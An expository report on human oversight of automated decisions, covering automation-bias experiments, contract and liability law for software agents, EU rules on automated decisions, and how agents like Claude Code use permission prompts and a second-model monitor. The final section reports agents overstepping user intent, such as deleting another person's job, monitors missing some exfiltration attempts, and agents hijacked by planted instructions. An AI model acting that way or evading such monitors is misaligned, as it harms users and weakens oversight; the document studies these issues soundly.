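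On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in tasks where people had to make decisions. According to MIT Sloan, the main exceptions were tasks at which people were better than the AI and tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing. *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox*, from the newsletter Design Meets AI, points out that people with AI still usually did better than people without it.

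A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a manager makes the right choice in 70 cases out of 100. An agent recommends a choice in each case. The manager rejects one in ten of its good recommendations and corrects half of its bad ones.

| | Agent right in 90 cases | Agent right in 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 70 | 70 |
| Agent alone | 90 | 60 |
| Good recommendations the manager accepts | 81 | 54 |
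| Bad recommendations the manager corrects | 5 | 20 |
| Manager and agent together | 86 | 74 |

The manager gets 70 right alone and 86 with the better agent's advice, but that agent would have got 90 right alone. The manager and the weaker agent together get more right than either would alone. The manager is equally good at checking both agents, but the better one makes fewer mistakes for the manager to correct and gives more good advice that the manager can wrongly reject.

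The programs in these experiments date from mid-2023 or earlier, so the average is a poor guide to the language models of 2026. The pattern behind it may last longer. As agents become better than their users at more decisions, leaving the final choice to a person will more often make the result less accurate, unless people also get better at telling which advice to reject. There may still be good reasons to leave the choice to the person, even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

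When Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong suggestions from a decision-support system as they read mammograms, both beginners and experts made less accurate diagnoses, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the system. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies of people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice, but considered research on modern workplaces with AI limited.

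### Warnings and second opinions

Designers often respond to automation bias by telling people to check the software. Skitka's NASA report includes an experiment that tested this approach with 144 students in the same kind of simulated flight. Some worked alone and others in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The researchers gave the students one of three kinds of training. They told the first group that it could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and the second that it must. They told the third group that it must check, and also explained the two mistakes people tend to make with such aids and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

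| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, with the two mistakes explained | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically reliable difference. Students who received it still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. It also did not help students notice the events that the aid failed to announce, and they missed an average of 1.85 out of six. People can check an instruction when it arrives, but they can catch a missing one only by watching constantly, which Bainbridge had said people could not do.

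The "Verify" prompt had no measurable effect on either kind of mistake. An approval step that only displays "Are you sure?" may therefore add little protection, since people can click through it without checking anything, just as Bainbridge's operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

Adding a second person didn't help either. The co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which represented a real co-pilot's other duties, so someone with nothing else to do might still catch more errors. But a colleague who checks an agent's work in an office usually has other duties too. Skitka reports that a related NASA study with two-pilot crews also found automation bias.

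### Asking for the person's judgement first

Another approach is to have people form their own opinion before they see the program's. The pilots in Layton's study came close to this when they plotted their own routes. Doing so made them think harder about the forecast, but sometimes left them with less efficient routes.

A program can also combine the opinions of people and machines after each has judged the case. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Adding a single AI model to a group of doctors noticeably improved the group's diagnoses, as did adding a doctor to a group of models. The researchers attributed this to doctors and models making different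 kinds of mistakes, which tend to cancel out.

This advantage depends on keeping the opinions separate. Suppose a doctor and a program are each wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they work separately, the doctor will be wrong in only about four of the 20 cases the program gets wrong. In the other 16 their answers will differ, so someone can look again. If the doctor reads the program's answer first and follows wrong advice as often as Skitka's students did with the normal training, the doctor will be wrong in about 13 of those 20 cases. They will then give the same wrong diagnosis about three times as often, with no disagreement to prompt a second look.

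A doctor who gives a separate opinion must work out every case in full, so the program makes the diagnosis more accurate but doesn't save the doctor any work. That may be worthwhile for a difficult diagnosis but not for a meeting invitation. The cases in the analysis were written descriptions, so the doctors did not have to examine a patient or decide which facts to collect.

Critiquing, the method Miller used in ATTENDING, also makes the person think first, though its benefits remained largely unproven. If the program misses a bad plan, a doctor may take its silence as approval, just as Skitka's students assumed nothing had happened when their aid was silent.

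Layton and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the computer would find the best route on each side of a storm and leave the pilot to compare them. They hoped this would make pilots look at the weather before choosing. They also suggested having the program warn pilots about any route that passed too close to a developing storm. They did not test either idea, and cautioned that pilots might concentrate on the routes they were shown and overlook a better one that the computer had missed.

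## The law on agents' mistakes and on decisions reserved for people

Some of an agent's mistakes get through even careful checking, and someone has to bear the loss. The law usually starts by treating an agent's actions as those of whoever uses it. Legislatures have also reserved some decisions for people, chiefly to protect those affected, such as loan applicants.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

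By the 1990s, a car maker's computer could order parts from a supplier's computer without anyone at either company reading the order. It was debatable whether the companies had agreed to anything. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for the American states, addressed this in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Under section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer.

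The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but the commissioners wrote in their comments that they regarded it as a tool. A company that programs a computer to reorder stock has made the order itself, just as if an employee had typed it. The company's intention to buy comes from having programmed and used the computer. The commissioners knew that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition with that in mind.

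In law, an agent is normally a person or company with authority to act for a principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, excludes computer programs and treats them as instruments of the people who use them. The difference matters when a delegate exceeds their authority. If a secretary orders a van without permission, the manager can usually refuse to pay, unless the manager gave the dealer reason to think the secretary could buy one. If the manager does refuse, the dealer may have a claim against the secretary. If the manager's software orders the van, the order is the manager's own, because there is no second person whose authority could be questioned.

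### Mistakes by a person and mistakes by an agent

Section 10 of the Act protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website, and the site offers no chance to correct the number. The shopper can cancel by promptly telling the shop and returning the goods, as long as the shopper has not benefited from them.

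The commissioners reasoned that two people can often correct a mistake before either has acted on it, whereas a program may already have shipped the goods. They wanted to give businesses a reason to add a confirmation screen, and they did not allow the parties to waive this protection by agreement.

The owner of an agent gets no equivalent right when the agent makes the mistake:

| What goes wrong | What the shopper can do |
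|---|---|
| The shopper types 1,000, and the shop's program offers no chance to correct it | Cancel, under the conditions above |
| The shopper types 1,000, and confirms it on a screen that repeats the number | Rely on the ordinary law of mistake |
| The shopper's own agent orders 1,000 | Rely on the ordinary law of mistake |
| The two sides agreed on an error check that would have caught the mistake, and only the shopper used it | Cancel |

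The ordinary law of mistake gives buyers less protection. Broadly, if only the buyer was mistaken, they can escape the contract if the seller knew or had reason to know of the mistake, and in a few other circumstances. A shop that receives an order for 1,000 chairs from a private house probably has reason to know. But if the agent orders twelve chairs instead of ten, the shop has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the owner will probably have to pay for all twelve.

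A confirmation screen is an approval step, and once the shop provides one, the shopper loses the special right to cancel. This protects the shop even though the screen, like the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment, may catch few mistakes. If the shopper's own agent clicks through the screen, no person sees the number.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Under the law of mistake, the outcome usually depends on what the other party knew when it made the contract. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply this law to trades that programs had made while nobody was watching.

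Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept trading going. B2C2, a trading company, used a program written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The program normally worked out its prices from other orders on the exchange. Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, to start from when there were too few orders.

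The failure took six days to develop:

1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its own trading program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether.
2. By 19 April, the exchange had very few orders left for trading ether against bitcoin.
3. The exchange's software used those few orders to value the accounts of two customers who were trading with borrowed ether. It calculated that they might not be able to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
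4. B2C2's program had too little to work from, so it offered ether at about its fallback price. The exchange's software bought it.

The programs made thirteen trades at about 250 times the going rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although filled orders were irreversible under its terms, and B2C2 sued.

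Quoine argued that its two customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a term. A court can also set a contract aside if one side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But the programs that made the trades had no knowledge, and no person knew about the trades until they were over.

Four of the five judges looked at what Boonen had known from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had set the fallback price knowing, or with reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he had meant to profit from that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. He had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect his company if something unexpected happened, and he had thought such trades unlikely.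 The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much since the trades, so B2C2 was left with a claim for damages.

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, disagreed. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them should not have to accept whatever results from an obvious breakdown. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen had answered that question the morning after the trades, when he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought that B2C2 should give up a windfall it could return without harming anyone, and that the answer should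 be the same if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. This approach lets traders rely on a completed trade when they make others. But it can put a company that supervises its agent in a worse position than one that doesn't. If B2C2's program had asked Boonen to approve such strange prices, he might have realised that something was wrong, and B2C2 would have found it harder to keep the money. The majority limited this problem by taking into account anything a person learned before the trade, and by treating someone who deliberately ignores the obvious as having known it.

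The judges' approach may not work for newer agents. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so the judges could trace the price to a number Boonen had chosen. A language-model agent that bargains with a supplier may offer a price that nobody chose, and its developer, the company that deployed it and the user who instructed it may each have known something different. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

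### An international rule for unexpected actions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It covers both deterministic programs and those whose output can vary. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. In the guide published with the text, UNCITRAL (2025) starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does.

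Article 7 attributes each action to a person, using whatever method the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to whoever used the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected. To identify the user, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A manager who rents an agent from a software company would probably be the user in dealings with a supplier, but may still have a claim against the software company.

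Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes an exception for surprising results. The other party cannot rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose a manager tells an agent to buy ten chairs and it orders a thousand. A furniture dealer who has supplied the same small office for years could hardly believe the manager wanted a thousand, so the dealer couldn't hold the manager to the order. The manager would still be bound by an order for ten chairs in an ugly colour.

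Under this article, *Quoine* might have ended as Mance wanted. The two customers could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market price. A court would still have had to decide whether B2C2 could be expected to know this when none of its staff were looking at the trades.

### When a customer relies on wrong advice

A company can also be liable for software that only gives information. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned an answer from the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. After a grandmother's death, Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied in time, and did not get the reduction.

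Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

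The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had offered no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that showed it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected every known fault could have a defence, although a customer who received a rare wrong answer would have lost as much money as Moffatt.

Moffatt's claim also depended on his having relied on the chatbot's answer. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and never published it. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors would not have taken the statement as fact, and that Walters had shown neither negligence nor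 any loss. Walters sued for defamation, so the legal tests differed from those in Moffatt's case. But the two results suggest that a warning protects a company better when the user has reason to doubt the answer than when a customer asks an airline about its own fares.

A new EU directive on product liability removes the need to prove carelessness for some kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the person has shown that it is likely.

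Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after its release. This bears on a question Shneiderman and Maes left open: who is responsible when an agent learns something its maker did not foresee? The maker can't escape liability merely because the agent learned the behaviour after the sale.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses. If a defective agent destroyed a family's photographs, the family could claim against its maker, but Moffatt could not have used the directive to recover an air fare, nor could a company use it to recover the profit on a lost contract.

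### Decisions that a program may not make alone

Compensation comes after the harm, and some harms are hard to put right with money. A person wrongly refused a job or a loan may never know why. In 1978, France barred its courts from using automated profiles of people as a basis for decisions that assessed their behaviour. Public authorities and companies could use such profiles, but not as the only basis for a decision. Weizenbaum had argued in 1976 that judging in court should be left to people.

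Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive extended the weaker form of this rule across the Union. It gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their work, creditworthiness or conduct. A company could still make such a decision when entering into a contract with someone, if it granted the person's request or let them give their point of view.

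Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps the same idea. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

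These rules protect the person affected by a decision, who is usually not the agent's principal. A manager's agent can accept or decline ordinary meetings without triggering Article 22. If the manager uses the same agent to turn down job applicants, the article probably applies, even if the manager is happy with the results.

The word "solely" in Article 22 puts the boundary at about the point where the 1978 scale of automation moves from asking for approval to deciding. A lender whose program waits for a clerk's approval seems to fall outside the article, even if the clerk approves everything. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidance they adopted in 2018. They advised that token involvement does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

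### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her and how it had used it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation of how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

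The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

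In Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, SCHUFA's software analysed information, and the lender selected and carried out the decision. The court focused on what usually happened after a low score rather than on this division. Its reasoning could apply to any agent that only recommends, if people nearly always follow its recommendations.

The judgment leaves lenders unsure how strongly they may rely on a score. A lender that follows the score in 95 cases out of 100 may be approving refusals without reading them, or may have studied each case and found the score usually right. The percentage doesn't show which, so a more informative test would be whether the lender's staff depart from the score when they learn something it leaves out, such as a recent inheritance.

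In 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that handing over an algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough.

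American judges have also had to decide how much influence makes software part of a decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claimed that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him on grounds including race and age when he applied for more than a hundred jobs. Workday replied that the employers did the hiring. A federal judge allowed the claim to continue in July 2024, reasoning that the software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Workday could therefore be the employers' agent in the legal sense, though its software could not. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. These were early rulings, and neither decided whether Workday had discriminated.

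### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts what a program may decide alone. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to supervise "high-risk" AI systems, whether those systems recommend or decide. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Military systems fall outside the Act and have their own rules.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also remain aware of automation bias. The last requirement, included in the text reproduced by another firm, activeMind.legal, is that overseers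 be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The article therefore avoids the mistake Wiener described of giving an operator an off switch without the information needed to use it. It is less clear how much a provider can achieve by making people aware of automation bias, since explaining the bias to Skitka's students only partly protected them from it.

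The provider also controls only some of the causes. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context. A provider can write a clear warning, but the employer decides how much time a reviewer has for each case. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

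Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Except in some policing and border cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Checking separately is important because Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, did no better than people working alone. But two people who check separately can still share a weakness, such as a tendency to trust the machine.

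None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. The rules were due to apply to most of them from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to delay them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, will follow on 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the amendments more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had only bought itself more time.

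### Green's objection

A longer delay would not help if people can't do what such rules require of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and some required officials' involvement to be "meaningful".

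Green argued from the experimental evidence that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms. They follow bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. Requiring the official's involvement to be meaningful does not solve the problem, because nobody has shown how to make it meaningful.

His second criticism was that these policies can do harm. An agency may adopt a flawed algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, because it believes a person will catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the official who approved it gets the blame, even though they may have had little time to study the case and no way to check the calculation. The managers who bought the algorithm and the company that sold it escape much of the responsibility.

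Green proposed replacing this reliance on individuals with what he called institutional oversight, in two stages. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval through a democratic process.

Suppose a welfare office wants software to flag fraudulent claims. Under an ordinary oversight policy, it could buy the software and have a caseworker approve each flag. Under Green's proposal, it would first have to test whether caseworkers notice wrong flags, using claims it already knew to be valid or fraudulent. If they caught only a third of the wrong flags, the office could not present their approval as an adequate safeguard. It would have to improve the arrangement, find another protection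 or give up the software.

### The case for keeping the rules

Green's evidence is stronger against routine approval than against appeals. Most of the experiments he relied on tested people who saw a program's advice and had no particular reason to doubt it. Someone who contests a decision under Article 22 gives the reviewer a reason to doubt it, and often new facts as well. For example, a claimant can explain that the software has confused two people with the same name. The reviewer can then check that specific point instead of watching for any possible mistake. However, many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

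Imperfect checking also has some value. If software wrongly refuses 1,000 people a benefit and caseworkers catch a third of the mistakes, more than 300 people are better off. Green could answer that the office might never have bought the software without the false assurance of a human check, and then all 1,000 would have been better off. Which argument is right depends on what the office would have done without the check. If it would have automated the decision anyway, removing the caseworkers would only make things worse.

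Green's alternative would be slow and expensive, since an agency would have to run experiments and hold a public review even for software that turned out to be good. Officials could also learn to satisfy the reviewers with weak evidence. His proposal was also for governments. Voters can reasonably expect a say in how their welfare office judges claims, but it is unclear who would hold a democratic review of software that thousands of private employers and lenders buy.

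His demand for evidence would be easier to apply. Before a company claims that recruiters can oversee the hiring system it sells, it could test whether typical recruiters notice the system's bad recommendations at a realistic speed and workload. The law could still require the company to give rejected applicants a person to appeal to.

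## How language-model agents divide acting from asking, 2023 to 2026

Auto-GPT, an open-source program from 2023, gave a language model a goal and let it work out the steps. It asked its user to approve each step unless the user switched on "continuous mode". Developers have since looked for something in between, because an agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take hundreds of steps, only a few of which can do much harm.

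### Agreeing on limits before the work starts

One solution is to ask most of the questions at the beginning. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, requires an agent and its user to share a clear "scope of autonomy". The scope sets out which smaller goals the agent may pursue, how much time or money it may spend, and when it must stop for approval. The agent must ask before going beyond the scope, even if the extra step seems to be in the user's best interest. Every scope has a time limit and also binds any other agents that help with the work.

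OpenAI thought asking users to confirm every step would be impractical, and that too many trivial questions could get them into the habit of saying yes to everything. It wanted agents to ask about the uncertainties that mattered most, and otherwise to generally assume that the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want.

Within the scope, the agent should prefer actions that it can easily undo, and keep a clear record of what it has done. OpenAI says an agent should minimise side effects such as purchases, sent emails and deleted files. In one example, a user asks for help unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. The agent offers to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. Weld and Etzioni's planner took similar precautions because it followed a rule it could not break, whereas a language model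 has to recognise the danger each time.

### Booking a trip to London

Another of OpenAI's examples is a business trip. The user asks the agent to book flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport for 15 to 18 March, using a saved travel account. Suppose the user is a manager, and the agent also has a second model checking its actions, as some programming agents now do. With invented prices, the booking might go like this:

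1. The agent restates the job and waits for a yes. It proposes non-stop flights that reach London on 15 March and return on the 18th, three nights in a hotel, local transport, a limit of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours.
2. It compares flights and hotels without asking, since looking at them changes nothing.
3. It finds a flight for $1,500, but the only free hotel near Canary Wharf costs $900 a night. With $250 for transport, the trip would come to $4,450, so the agent asks whether to raise the limit or look farther away.
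4. The manager chooses a cheaper hotel. Before each payment, the second model checks whether the manager's instructions cover it. The flight and hotel pass. Travel insurance from an unfamiliar website doesn't, because the manager never asked for any.
5. The agent pays, then reports what it booked, what everything cost and how long the manager has to cancel.

The order of the agent's steps matters. If it had bought a non-refundable flight before looking at hotels, it could still have asked about the budget, but the manager would have had fewer good choices left.

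In OpenAI's example, the user never mentions a budget or asks for non-stop flights. The agent suggests both, and a busy manager may approve them because they are already on the list, much as Layton's pilots fell back on the computer's route. Still, users can catch some mistakes in a plan that they would miss in a later prompt. A flight from San Francisco that reaches London on 15 March normally leaves on the 14th. A manager who meant to leave on the 15th could notice this in the plan, but would probably miss it in a message asking only whether to pay $1,500.

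### Permission lists and a second model

Claude Code is a programming agent made by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Much like Auto-GPT, it originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could list actions it could take without asking, or turn the prompts off. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced another option, in which a second model approves actions instead of the user.

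Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system sorts actions:

- The agent can read and search files freely, and do anything that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
- It can edit files inside the project, because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes.
- The second model checks everything else, including most commands, requests to websites and work that the agent hands to other agents.

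The second model compares each action with what the user asked for. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence whether it approves an action. A separate check looks for instructions that an attacker may have planted in a web page or file. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

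Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to catch agents that make honest mistakes or do more than the user wanted. In an example adapted from the company's records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer system, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have been someone else's.

Anthropic tested the second model on three sets of actions:

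| Actions | Number | Second model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |

The 17 per cent represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Even with a rate as low as 0.4 per cent, most blocks could be false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the second model would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks out of six would be false alarms. It therefore makes sense for a block to make the agent try another approach instead of ending the session.

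### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic reported in the same account that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent and treated it as a sign that many people approved by reflex. The percentage alone can't show this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of commands if that many were harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they pay more attention to plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

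An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the second model. Its published totals imply these results:

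| | Second model blocked it | Second model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the second model caught 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the second model missed, so using both checks would have raised the total to just under 90 per cent. The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

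This is close to the kind of test Green wanted organisations to run before relying on human review. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they might have read less carefully than a programmer whose company could lose its customer records. The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on a long series of prompts, because the gap between 14 and 89 per cent is so large.

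Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose how to run their sessions, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

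By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts at some point or told it to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with no prompts. For these users, a second model adds a check where there would otherwise be none.

How much a second model's review adds depends on the agent. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack each of several agents with planted instructions. Of these attempts, 19 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access, and about 6 per cent when a second model reviewed its actions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but auto mode had little to prevent, since fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

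On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

### How users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

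Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts until it next stops. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

That is a reasonable interpretation, but experienced users may also have interrupted more because they gave Claude harder tasks. The figures do not show whether people interrupted in time. Watching an agent is well suited to programming because people can test the code and go back to an earlier version. It would not help much with an email, which the agent can send before anyone reads it.

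In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half the actions in the sample involved software engineering, so this average is a poor guide to an agent that writes to customers all day. Claude itself classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting most of them.

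About 73 per cent of the actions seemed to involve a person in some way. Anthropic considers such figures upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. This is partly because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, although longer tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong.

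### Whether models know when to ask

An agent can also limit itself by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for half a million pauses and half a million interruptions:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
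|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
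| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Claude therefore seems to have some sense of when a task is uncertain. But as Anthropic acknowledges, counting Claude's questions can't show whether they were the right ones. An agent might ask which colour to make a button and then delete a database without asking. In about a third of the interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, and some of these interruptions might have been unnecessary if Claude had asked a question first.

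A better test uses cases in which someone judged that the agent went too far. Anthropic's test of auto mode included 52 real actions that either an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. Because Anthropic collected only such cases, they don't measure how often agents overstep, but they do illustrate why consent is hard to judge. When the second model wrongly allowed an action, it had usually identified the danger but classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, the user might have asked the agent to tidy up some work without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history, or might have approved something similar earlier.

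Language-model assistants scored low to moderate overall in tests of whether they support their users' control, including by asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. Results varied widely between developers, and more capable models did not consistently do better.

### Levels based on the user's role

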